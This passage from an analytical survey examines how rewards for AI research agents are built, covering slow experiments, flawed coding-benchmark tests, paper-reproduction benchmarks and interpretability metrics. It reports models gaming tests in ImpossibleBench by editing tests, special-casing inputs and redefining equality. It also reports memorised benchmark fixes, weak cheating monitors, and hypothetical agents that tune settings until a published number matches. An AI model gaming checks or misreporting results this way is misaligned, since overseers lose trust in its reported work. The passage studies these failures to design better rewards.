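Repeating a run to remove noise is slow, because a single run can already take a long time. The table compares the price of one reward with that of 10,000, about as many as a modest training run needs.

| Reward | Time and hardware | GPU-hours for one | GPU-hours for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Seconds, on an ordinary processor | 0 | 0 |
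| Kernel timing, as Li and colleagues did it | 30 minutes, one GPU | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Fine-tuning run, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment | About 30 minutes, one GPU | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Small pretraining run, as in Si and colleagues' experiment | 25 minutes, eight GPUs | 3.3 | 33,000 |

More hardware shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total GPU time. Si and colleagues needed 1,024 GPUs to test 128 pretraining ideas at once. The same batch would take 53 hours on eight GPUs, and each batch produces only one update of the model.

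The price rises again if the agent runs several experiments within one rollout. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, give the time for one training example as proportional to

N · T_max · c_exec

where N is the number of rollouts in a group, T_max the largest number of steps in a rollout, and c_exec the time to run the code once. On tasks from MLE-bench, a collection of past data-science competitions from the website Kaggle, c_exec averaged 196 seconds. Eight rollouts of 20 steps would then take 8.7 hours if they ran one after another. With a five-second unit test they would take 13 minutes.

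For most other agents, running the environment takes up a small part of training time. In *AutoForge* (2025), which trains agents in simulated environments, running and updating the language model took six times as long as running the environment.

### The drift towards fast programs

When experiments are slow, developers run many in parallel and often update the model before they all finish. Updating early can favour fast experiments over good ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), Yang, He-Yueya and Liang trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on Kaggle tasks. The model wrote one program per rollout, and its reward was the program's score on the test data.

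One task was to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed. During training, the average running time of the programs fell sharply, and the agent settled on a logistic regression that ran in under a second and scored 0.64. One slower program, a random forest with tuned settings, took 115 seconds and scored 0.66.

Yang and colleagues explain the drift as follows. Let π(x) be the probability that the model chooses action x (here, a program), Δt_x the action's running time and A_x its average advantage. In a training period of length T, they write, the learner collects about

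n_x ≈ π(x) · T / Δt_x

results of action x. Each result pushes the weights in the direction ∇log π(x), which makes x more likely, in proportion to its advantage. The total push is therefore

G_x = (π(x) · T / Δt_x) · ∇log π(x) · A_x

An action that runs in half the time gets twice the push. Their remedy, the *duration-aware gradient*, multiplies each result's contribution by its running time, which cancels Δt_x:

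G′_x = π(x) · T · ∇log π(x) · A_x

In practice they divide the running times by the batch average, so that one long run doesn't cause an enormous update.

### Where the derivation fails

The formula for n_x is wrong for the most obvious set-up, in which each of several processes, called actors, samples an action, runs it to the end and samples the next. Suppose the model chooses equally often between a 1-minute action and a 60-minute action, and one actor works for 6,100 minutes. The formula predicts 3,050 fast results and 51 slow ones. But an average action takes 30.5 minutes, so the actor completes 200 actions, about 100 of each kind. The slow ones use 6,000 of the 6,100 minutes, but they finish as often as the fast ones. The correct count is

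n_x = π(x) · T / (average running time of all actions)

The denominator is the same for every action, so in the long run there is no bias to correct. Multiplying by running time would create a bias, because it would count each slow result 60 times as heavily as a fast one. The published formula would hold if π described how the actors divided their time rather than how often they chose each action.

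The drift that Yang and colleagues observed needs another explanation. One possibility is that the learner updates after a short window, before slow results arrive. If 128 actors start together, about 128 fast results arrive in the first several minutes and no slow ones arrive for an hour, so any update in that hour uses only fast results. Slow results still count if the learner accepts them later, but the model will have changed by then. A learner that discards old results will never use them.

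Yang and colleagues' algorithm has such a window. It samples m · B programs and updates the model as soon as B have finished. With B = 128, the example works out like this:

| Programs started | Fast results in the batch | Slow results in the batch | Weight that would restore balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (m = 1) | 64 | 64 | 1 |
| 192 (m = 1.5) | 96 | 32 | 3 |
| 384 (m = 3) | 128 | 0 | None |

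The duration-aware gradient would use a weight of 60 in every row. That weight is too large in the first two rows, and the third row has no slow result for it to multiply.

A time limit also favours fast programs. With a 30-minute limit, a 60-minute action always times out. If the learner scores the timeout as a failure, weighting updates by duration strengthens this bias, because a long failure gets a larger negative update than a short one. Simple programs also tend to have fewer bugs, which gives them an advantage regardless of how long they run.

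In the pizza experiment, the weighting helped the agent find slower but better programs, including some that used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Running times still fell during training, though, so time limits or bugs could also be part of the cause.

### Partial credit and the 12 Kaggle tasks

If the reward is only a score on test data, a program that can't load its data gets the same reward as one that does everything right and then saves its answers in the wrong place. A small model that seldom writes a working program therefore gets the failure score nearly every time. To give partial credit, Yang and colleagues had a second, frozen copy of Qwen2.5-3B insert print statements into each program, such as "loaded data" and "trained model". A complete failure scored −10, and each expected line in the output added 0.1. With seven such lines, a program that broke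 after importing its packages scored −9.9, and one that broke at the end scored −9.3. A valid submission received its actual score, generally between −1 and 1.

The frozen copy is meant to keep a model in training from learning to print the lines without doing the work. It may not be enough, because half of the prompts were requests to improve an earlier program and included that program's output, so the agent could copy the lines from there. Faking all seven lines adds only 0.7 to the reward, while a valid submission adds about nine more, so the incentive to fake them matters mostly on tasks the model can't yet solve. With partial credit, the average score in the experiments rose faster and fewer training runs ended without a valid program.

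The researchers trained the model separately on each of 12 tasks, for one to three days on eight GPUs. They compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, which kept its weights fixed and used an agent program called AIDE to search for solutions for 24 hours. The trained model did better on nine of the 12 tasks, including one on which Claude made no valid submission. It outperformed Claude by 22% on average.

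The comparison favours the trained model in several ways. Its reward was its score on the test data, and its reported result was the best of 128 programs by that same score. The researchers also chose only tasks on which the untrained model could already produce a valid program. They didn't test whether training on one task helps with another. Still, the gains over the same small model running in AIDE are often too large for lucky selection to explain. On a task about matching phrases in patents, the score rose from 0.065 to 0.527.

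### Charging each action for its time

Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, treat running time as a cost. Their method maximizes the *reward rate*, the long-run reward per unit of time, by replacing each reward r with a relative reward:

r̃ = r − ρ̂ · δ

Here δ is the running time and ρ̂ is the estimated reward that the agent could have earned per unit of time by using that time well.

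The method subtracts a penalty for each minute an action takes. The penalty depends on the best actions and the best actions depend on the penalty, so the method improves the two in turn. Suppose a 1-minute action scores 0.64 and a 60-minute action scores 0.90. With no penalty, the slow action is better. It scores 0.90 / 60 = 0.015 per minute, which becomes the new penalty. The fast action is then worth 0.64 − 0.015 = 0.625 and the slow one is worth 0. The fast action scores 0.64 per minute, so the penalty rises to 0.64. The fast action is now worth 0 and the slow one is worth 0.90 − 38.4 = −37.5. The fast action is still better, so the penalty stops changing. Tian and Yang can't list the options like this for a language model, which can write any number of programs, so they estimate the penalty from past results.

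The reward rate makes the model prefer the one-minute run that scores 0.64 to the one-hour run that scores 0.90, whereas duration weighting tries to stop running time from affecting what the model learns, so that it would come to prefer the 0.90. Preferring the 0.64 makes sense if the agent can use the other 59 minutes to improve its result. But scores don't add up across models, so sixty models that score 0.64 are no substitute for one that scores 0.90.

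Unlike the ordinary policy gradient, the reward rate also depends on which score counts as zero reward. For example, suppose one program scores 0.64 in five seconds and another scores 0.80 in ten. If rewards are counted from a score of zero, the first program gets more reward per second (0.128 against 0.080). On a test where guessing scores 0.5, counting from 0.5 would be just as natural, and the second program would then get more (0.030 against 0.028).

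Penalizing running time creates a new way to cheat, since a program that crashes on its first line receives almost no penalty. Tian and Yang therefore give every failure the penalty for the full time limit and subtract a further 10.

One experiment compared Qwen3.5-4B trained on reward rate with the same model trained on scores alone, using 22 MLE-bench tasks. After a fixed time budget, the reward-rate version did 19.2% better on average, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. On a task that involved matching horror stories to their writers, it wrote a logistic regression that ran in 5 seconds and had a log loss (lower is better) of 0.469. The version trained on scores alone wrote a gradient-boosting program that took 13 seconds and had a log loss of 0.727. The faster program is sometimes also the better one, so a drift towards short running times doesn't by itself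 show that training has gone wrong.

On the NanoGPT speedrun, Tian and Yang report that the loss fell below the 3.28 target by a margin 85.7% larger than with ordinary training. If ordinary training ended 0.010 below the target, for example, their method would end about 0.019 below it. The result comes from two repetitions of ten training steps each. The ordinary version's reward already included running time, and the two rewards weighted extra loss reduction differently, so the gain may come partly from that difference.

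### Why the average can rise without a better best idea

Si and colleagues stopped every run in their pretraining task after 25 minutes to avoid variable running times. The reward was 1/loss, or zero if the code failed. Over 68 rounds of training, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best reward in each round did not improve, just as in their experiment on mathematics training.

The reward formula explains much of this. The baseline's loss of 3.255 gives a reward of 0.307, and the best loss any model found in the separate search experiments, 3.141, gives 0.318. Matching the best known idea instead of the baseline therefore adds 0.011, while avoiding a crash adds 0.307, about 27 times as much. An idea as good as the best known one would have to run successfully 96.5% of the time to match the average reward of a harmless change that never crashes. The whole rise in average reward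 could come from fewer crashes, since if every working idea only matched the baseline, an increase in the share of working ideas from 63% to 80% would produce it.

A different formula would help, but the policy gradient would still maximize the average reward of a single attempt. Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.50, and a risky kind of idea scores 0.69 one time in twenty and 0 otherwise. The risky kind averages 0.035, so training teaches the model to avoid it. A researcher who could test 128 ideas and keep the best would choose the risky kind, because 99.9% of such batches would include at least one idea that scores 0.69.

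The two ideas that came to dominate Si and colleagues' experiment were replacing one standard normalization layer with another and averaging a model's weights over recent checkpoints. The model proposing the ideas also wrote less and less reasoning before each proposal. Early in training, the proposals with the longest reasoning had failed more often, probably because they were more complicated. The researchers tried showing the model its earlier results, rewarding length and penalizing similar ideas. None clearly helped in the first rounds, and the researchers stopped these attempts early.

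Some ideas failed because the separate model that wrote the code couldn't implement them. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet implemented its own ideas for the mathematics task, 84% ran successfully, compared with 42% when GPT-5 wrote the code for Sonnet's ideas. Giving such failures zero reward can teach a model to avoid good ideas.

### Credit for one decision in a long project

The same confusion arises within a single agent's work. A project may involve choosing a dataset, a method and a dozen settings, and GRPO gives all of these choices the same credit, based on the final score. Suppose a rollout has 20 decisions that affect the final score independently and equally. The other 19 add noise to the estimate of any one decision's effect. By the earlier formula for noisy rewards, learning that effect takes 20 times as many rollouts as it would if each decision had its own score.

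Discounting, which Kevin used for GPU kernels, gives more credit to steps shortly before a good result and, over a long project, almost none to the earliest steps. With Kevin's discount factor of 0.4, the first of ten turns gets credit for 0.03% of the last turn's score, even if everything else depended on the method chosen in that first turn.

Zhou and colleagues divide the reward into milestones. An agent gets up to 0.1 for formatting its reasoning correctly, 0.3 for a valid submission, 0.1 for beating the median competitor, and a further 0.2 for reaching the bronze threshold, 0.2 for silver and 0.1 for gold. Two weak rollouts now often get different scores, so the model has something to learn from. But apart from the formatting term, the reward still depends only on the final submission, so it can't show which of the 20 steps led to the medal.

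### Cheaper substitutes for the experiment

Zhou and colleagues mainly wanted to make the experiments themselves faster. They used language models to adapt 60 Kaggle tasks to new subjects and write code that generates small artificial datasets. A task about classifying animal pictures might become one about damaged roads, where a hidden rule sets the severity of the damage from the share of edge pixels in the image. The resulting 848 tasks had 50 to 200 examples each, while the originals averaged about 4 million. Average running time fell from 196 to 14 seconds.

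Training on these artificial tasks carried over to real ones, but unevenly. On 22 real competitions, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters went from three medals to six in the set-up used for training, but stayed at three in AIDE. A 14-billion-parameter model went from four to five in the training set-up and from six to seven in AIDE. These counts are so small that one lucky competition would change them noticeably.

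The researchers also found that stronger models did better on the artificial tasks, so the tasks can distinguish strong agents from weak ones. But this doesn't show that the same methods work best on 150 examples as on 4 million, and a method that needs a lot of data probably won't do best on 150. Training excluded every rollout in which code ran for more than 90 seconds, so the agent could not learn when a longer run is worthwhile.

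Small models and early stopping favour methods that work quickly at a small scale. Si and colleagues didn't test whether their best ideas help larger models and warn that the ideas may not. The NanoGPT speedrun's short runs rule out slow-starting optimizers, though most of its gains carry over to a larger model. Stopping runs halfway can also reverse their ranking. The loss usually drops quickly when the learning rate falls near the end of training, so a run that keeps its learning rate high for longer may look worse at the halfway point but finish ahead.

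The substitute that takes the least compute is to predict the result without running the experiment. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) has a model predict which of two ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks, for example which of two jailbreaking methods will have the higher attack success rate. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains models with 8 billion parameters to make such comparisons. Because the experiments are already finished, checking a forecast takes almost no compute.

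Even a perfect forecaster would miss an experiment's exact score, because results vary between random seeds. *TasteVal* (2026) re-ran 24 experiments nine times each to measure this variation, and estimates that the lowest achievable average error is 0.211 times that of a simple reference forecast. Most published results report a success, so a forecaster trained on them may also learn to overrate anything new. This makes the 35 unpublished ideas in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* a more useful test than further published ones. Human experts can also overrate untested ideas. Si and colleagues report that language models' ideas looked convincing to expert reviewers but proved ineffective when researchers carried them out.

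An imperfect forecaster can still save a lot of money if it is used only to choose which experiments to run. Suppose ten of 1,000 ideas are good, and the forecaster approves 70% of the good ones and 20% of the rest. The developer then runs 205 experiments and finds seven good ideas, or one for about every 29 experiments, compared with one for every 100 if it tested every idea. The other three good ideas are never tested, and they may include the most original, which resemble past successes least.

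Using the forecast as the reward is riskier. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) describes WMRL, a method that trains research agents this way. In the example, the forecaster's J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5, so if the errors were random, training would work, though slowly. But a model in training can learn which kinds of proposal the forecaster overrates. A developer could guard against this by running a random sample of the approved experiments throughout training and stopping if the forecasts rise while the real results don't.

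## Passing tests and reproducing published numbers when the reference may be wrong

A developer can avoid both slow experiments and unreliable forecasts by rewarding work that already has a reference answer. A coding task comes with tests that correct code should pass, and a published paper comes with numbers that a faithful replication should match. A program can check either kind of work by comparing it with the reference, as it does with the output of a GPU kernel. But some tests contain mistakes and some published numbers are wrong. In those cases, correct work goes unrewarded, and an agent that finds a way to produce the wrong answer gets the reward.

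### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its problems from bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the unrepaired code, but not the tests. Its fix must pass the tests the project's developers wrote for their own fix, as well as older tests that check that nothing else broke. In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of these problems, assigning three to each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

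Many of the 500 were still faulty. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded details that the bug report never mentioned. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed.
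- In 18.8%, the tests checked extra features. One problem described a single bug, but the developers had repaired three at once and their tests covered all three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. GPT-5.2 also passed the flawed tests for 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the release notes that introduced the parameter. When OpenAI then questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. On a problem like this, the reward goes to a model that remembers the developers' code rather than to an equally good programmer that has never seen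 it.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI explains that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks judged broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). Some tests were too strict, and some prompts left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behavior. Other tests were so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers put 9.4% of the benchmark in this last group, and the agents put 4.1% there. The earlier audit was unlikely to find many lenient tests, because it looked only at problems that a model often failed.

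The best model on SWE-bench Pro had passed 587 tasks, or 80.3%. By the lower count only 531 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Even if it passed all 30 tasks with lenient tests, at least 26 passes came from tasks with other flaws. It may have passed those by remembering the original code or correctly guessing the missing requirement. Rewarding such passes would train a model to guess what the test writers had in mind, which is useful but is a different skill from repairing the bug.

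### When no honest solution can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) broke tests on purpose in *ImpossibleBench* to see what models do when a test is wrong. In some tasks they changed one expected value, so that a test might require 5 where the specification implied 4. In others they kept the correct test and added one that contradicted it. They let the models read and edit the test files but told them not to change the tests and to follow the specification if the two conflicted, so a model could pass only by cheating.

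GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, it passed 2.9% of the tasks with one changed value. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for the test's input, counted function calls to return a different answer the second time, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

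GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks when given a loose prompt, but on 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. With the stricter prompt, o3 still cheated on 33%. Zhong and colleagues also let models end a SWE-bench task by flagging it for a human. This option reduced cheating on contradictory tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating, but the models then solved fewer of the original problems. Hiding tests also makes unstated requirements harder to meet, because a model can't look up the function name that a test expects.

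These experiments used 2025 models with fixed weights, and training could make cheating more common. A model learns nothing from an impossible task when every rollout fails, but GRPO strongly reinforces a rare pass even if the model cheated. Broken tests therefore teach a model that cheats occasionally to cheat more often, though they do little harm to one that never cheats. A developer could have another model check for cheating and withhold the reward when it finds any, but Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught only 42–65% of cheating on the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 86–89% on the simpler ones.

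### Re-running a paper's code

Researchers use "reproducing a result" to mean rerunning the released code, rebuilding the method from the paper's description, or testing the same claim on new data.

*CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether agents can re-run released code, with 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file. The agent has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as what accuracy a model reached.

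This was difficult for agents until recently. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.6% and GPT-5 scored 26.7% on the 45 test tasks at the hardest level, using an agent program called CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better when Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code, especially after some grading errors were corrected by hand. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard now lists the benchmark as solved.

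In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then searched the agents' logs for faults in the benchmark. Of the 45 tasks, 15 contained errors and 20 had a shortcut, with four in both groups. The correct answer to one task was the highest value on an axis, but the stored answer was the lowest. The shortcuts were files that came with the code, from which the agent could get the answer without reproducing anything. After the researchers removed or repaired the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, answered all 39 tasks in the revised benchmark correctly.

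These faults had been hard to find because weaker agents often got stuck installing software and never reached the questions. Wrong reference answers therefore matter more as agents improve. They affect few rewards while an agent fails most tasks for its own reasons, but they account for a large share of the remaining failures once it can do nearly everything.

### Rebuilding a result from its description

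*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to rebuild the experiments of 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference, without using the original code. The agent writes a repository with one script that runs all the experiments. The evaluator copies the repository to a clean machine and runs the script, which helps distinguish real results from numbers the agent typed in.

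For each paper, the researchers worked with one of its authors to write a rubric, which the agent doesn't see. The rubrics contain 8,316 small requirements in total. Some ask whether the code implements a step correctly, some whether an experiment ran, and some whether its result matches the paper. A language model marks each requirement 0 or 1, and the scores combine upwards through a tree:

S_parent = Σ w_i · S_i / Σ w_i

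Here S_i is the score of part i and w_i is its weight. Suppose a rubric gives weights of 2 to writing the code, 1 to running it and 2 to matching the results. A submission with correct code that runs but matches no result scores (2 + 1) / 5 = 60%.

The best agent in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were pursuing machine learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. The judge's verdicts matched human ones about 83% of the time.

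Partial credit is much easier to earn than a complete reproduction. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent configurations on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best earned a partial score of 59.08% but fully reproduced only 13.98% of the tasks. Agents often built plausible models and ran the simulations, but they were weakest at validating the results. An agent trained on partial credit alone could earn more than half the reward while rarely confirming a paper's findings.

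*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* replaces the rubric with a running time. Each of its 19 tasks gives the agent the code for one NanoGPT speedrun record and, in most versions, a description of the improvement behind the next. The score is the fraction of the speedup that the agent recovers:

fraction recovered = (t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_next)

If one record took 300 seconds and the next took 280, an agent that reaches 290 recovers half of the speedup. In the 2025 experiments, the best agent recovered about 46% on average when given pseudocode, a text description and a short paper. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20%. When an agent had to build on its own earlier code, it recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third. Agents have since contributed to speedrun records, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

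Under the formula, an agent that saves ten seconds gets the same score whether or not it used the idea in the description. The researchers therefore compared the agents' code with the human code, and found a modest correlation between similarity and recovered speedup.

When a claim is tested on new data, the original result may no longer be the right answer. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) has agents run such tests for 39 claims from the social and behavioral sciences, without supplying the new data. It scores the final outcome and gives partial credit at 3,128 checkpoints.

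### How often published results fail to reproduce

The failure rate in machine learning depends on what a researcher tries to reproduce and how the papers are chosen. Nadgir and colleagues re-ran the code of ten award-winning machine learning papers, checking one result from each. For eight papers, at least one attempt matched the published result. Another paper's code gave a different number, and the last gave no usable result. All ten had public code and data and needed less than 45 minutes of computing, so the success rate for ordinary papers is probably lower. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) cites failure rates above 50% in some fields outside machine learning, even with the original code and data.

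Rebuilding a method is harder. Edward Raff tried to implement 255 papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with 63.5% of them (*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, 2019).

Mismatches with published numbers often come from missing detail. A paper may omit a learning rate or a data preparation step, and a careful reader can make a reasonable choice that gives a different result. For this reason, Starace and colleagues gave agents clarifications from each paper's authors. They also found that the original code was often incomplete or contained bugs, so it doesn't always supply the missing detail. Software versions can also change a result. In one CORE-Bench task, the answer under Python 3.12 with newer libraries differs from the answer under Python 3.6.

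Data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training, can make the published number wrong. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Leaky code can reproduce the published number every time, while a correct version of the method scores lower. A paper that reports its luckiest seed causes a similar problem, because a typical new run will score below the published number.

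### What a reward for matching teaches

Suppose an environment contains 100 papers, and a faithful reimplementation matches the published result for 70 of them. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. An honest agent earns 70 points and scores 0 on the other 30 papers, even though its work on them was equally careful.

A second agent keeps changing choices that the papers don't document, such as the learning rate, the seed or the way of cleaning the data, until the published number appears. If each change has a one-in-ten chance of producing the number, the chance of success within 20 tries is

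1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

The second agent therefore matches about 26 of the remaining 30 papers and earns 96 points. More than a quarter of its matches are false, and the score doesn't show which ones. Both agents earn the same on the 70 sound papers, so the difference in reward comes entirely from the other 30, where an honest agent would report that the result doesn't reproduce.

Trying several settings can be legitimate, since an honest researcher who doesn't know the learning rate has to try some values. Requiring the same settings to match several results is a good way to tell finding the right settings from tuning until one number matches. If a wrong setting has an independent one-in-ten chance of matching each of five results, it matches all five only once in 100,000 tries on average. Results in the same paper usually rise and fall together, so the real protection is weaker, but still better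 than checking one number.

### Paying for a failure to reproduce

A developer could also reward an agent for reporting that a result doesn't reproduce. Let f be the reward for such a report. The table shows the reward three agents would receive on the 100 papers, assuming that the agent that adjusts its settings reports a failure on the four papers whose results it can't match.

| Agent | Pays f for any report of failure | Same, with f = 0.5 | Pays 1 only for a correct verdict |
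|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70 + 30f | 85 | 100 |
| Adjusts settings until the number appears | 96 + 4f | 98 | 74 |
| Reports failure on every paper | 100f | 50 | 30 |

Rewarding unchecked reports of failure can't make honesty the best strategy. The honest agent gets more reward than the one that adjusts its settings only if f is greater than 1, but then an agent that reports failure on every paper gets the most. The flag in Zhong and colleagues' experiment worked without a reward because the models were following an instruction. A model in training could learn to use a rewarded flag whenever a task looked hard.

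Rewarding only correct verdicts solves this problem, but the environment's builders then need to know which 30 papers fail. Current software isn't reliable enough to tell them. *PaperRepro* (2026) describes an agent that assesses whether social science papers reproduce. It was right about 50.9% of 112 papers, and only 33.3% of the hardest group. If the builders instead accept evidence from the agent being rewarded, that agent can introduce a bug and present the bad result as proof that the paper is wrong. An independent rerun of its code would confirm the bad result, so somebody would also have to inspect the implementation.

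### Tolerance bands and re-run references

An exact match is too strict for an experiment with random variation, so evaluators usually accept a range. CORE-Bench uses a 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the next result should fall. From n runs with a standard deviation of s, it is

mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

The factor t is large when there are few runs. With three runs it is 4.30, so the interval extends about 5.0 standard deviations each way. With ten runs the interval extends only about 2.4. If three runs have a standard deviation of half a point, the interval extends about 2.5 points either side of the mean. An agent could then run the old method instead of a new one that improves accuracy by one point, and still pass. If the interval comes from the agent's own runs, the agent can also widen it by making its results more erratic. The builders should therefore set the interval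 from their own runs and make it narrower than the effect the paper claims.

Benchmark builders can also replace the published number with one they have measured. The speedrunning benchmark times the human records on the same kind of machine that the agents use, which removes errors due to hardware and prevents a lucky published result from setting the target. But a few reruns may not reveal a problem. One CORE-Bench task gave the same answer in three runs during construction, but after several agents had failed it, two more runs showed that the answer varied.

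A re-run also repeats any bug in the original code. If the code leaks test data, the new reference is as inflated as the old one, and an agent that repairs the leak loses its reward. An agent can also cheat by finding the stored output and copying the answer, so the builders have to delete old results from the code they hand over and keep their own where the agent can't access them.

### Planting errors

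If nobody knows which papers are wrong, the builders can create errors themselves. They might change a number in a table or insert a bug into working code, then reward the agent for finding it. Because they know the right answer in advance, they can give no reward to an agent that forces a match with the altered number. ImpossibleBench also plants errors, but it uses them to measure cheating, not to reward agents for finding them. Planting errors isn't fully reliable. Zhong and colleagues had to discard 8.8% of their single-value changes to SWE-bench tests because the original repair, or code with no repair, still passed the changed tests.

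An agent could find many planted errors without checking any science. It may remember the published number, as the models remembered SWE-bench repairs, or look up the original paper online. It may also learn the habits of whoever plants the errors, such as usually altering a number in the main table. Using unpublished papers and varying the errors would make these shortcuts harder.

The builders also need a penalty for false alarms, or the agent will report an error everywhere. But if they plant errors in all 100 papers of the example without first checking them, they will penalize the agent for reporting errors that were already there. They can avoid this by using only papers they have already reproduced and inspected for bugs. The agent would then practice only on errors that somebody thought to plant, and it might still miss a leak that the original researchers had overlooked.

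## Interpretability metrics as rewards

Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its weights and its *activations*, the numbers it calculates between input and output. They might conclude, for instance, that one neuron responds to Portuguese text. Usually nobody already knows the right answer, whereas builders who plant an error in a paper know what the error is.

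Comparing an agent's explanation with a published one has the same problem as reproducing a published number. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that seemed competitive with human experts on six tasks from the literature, but the experts' explanations can be subjective or incomplete, and the agent may have remembered or guessed them. Most interpretability metrics therefore don't use a reference explanation.

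### Descriptions that predict when a neuron is active

The usual way to score a description of a neuron is to test whether it predicts the neuron's activity on new texts:

score = texts classified correctly / texts tested

In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini described 100 neurons from the texts that activated them most. It then used each description to classify 20 new texts, ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.565 for a small ordinary network and 0.866 for one that allows only a few neurons to be active at a time.

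A test like this barely penalises a description that is too broad. Suppose a neuron responds to 10 of 10,000 texts, and a description fits those 10 and 90 others. Across all the texts, 90% of the description's predictions of activity are wrong. But ten silent texts drawn at random will include on average only 0.09 of those 90, so the description's expected score is above 99%. A narrower description that misses one of the ten active texts scores 95%. An explainer trained on this score would learn to write broad descriptions.

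*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron responds to the dogs and the cat. Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the description of the neuron, and precision is the share of fitting pictures that activate it. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one.

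| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, recall doesn't penalize the overly broad description "animal", and precision doesn't penalize the overly narrow "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics by deleting half of the correct labels or adding an equal number of wrong ones. Only five metrics reliably fell in both cases: IoU, F1 (which combines precision and recall), correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation no longer passed when half of the test texts were chosen from those that activated the neuron most strongly, a common way to save money. A designer can also include texts that don't activate the neuron but resemble those that do, such as an English text about Portugal for a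 neuron that responds to Portuguese.

Developers already train models on such scores. Choi and colleagues generated several descriptions per neuron and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the best-scoring ones, as cited in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025). *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to explain why a reward model prefers one response to another. It rewrites the responses and uses the reward model's new scores as feedback on the explanation. The paper reports consistent improvements, but its method tests the reward model's inputs and outputs rather than its internals.

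The scoring procedure also has to stay fixed during training. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in description scores to choices in the pipeline that produces them.

### Circuits and the choice of ablation

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour. To test it, they disable everything else (*ablation*) and measure how much of the behaviour survives. A common form of the score is

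faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_ablated) / (m_full − m_ablated)

where m measures the behaviour in the circuit alone, in a model with every component ablated, and in the full model. It is the closed fraction with the ablated model as the baseline and the full model as the optimum.

Suppose a model has to complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", and m is the margin by which it prefers "Mary" to "John". The same circuit could score very differently under two kinds of ablation:

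| Replacement for the other components' output | Everything ablated | Circuit only | Full model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 25% |
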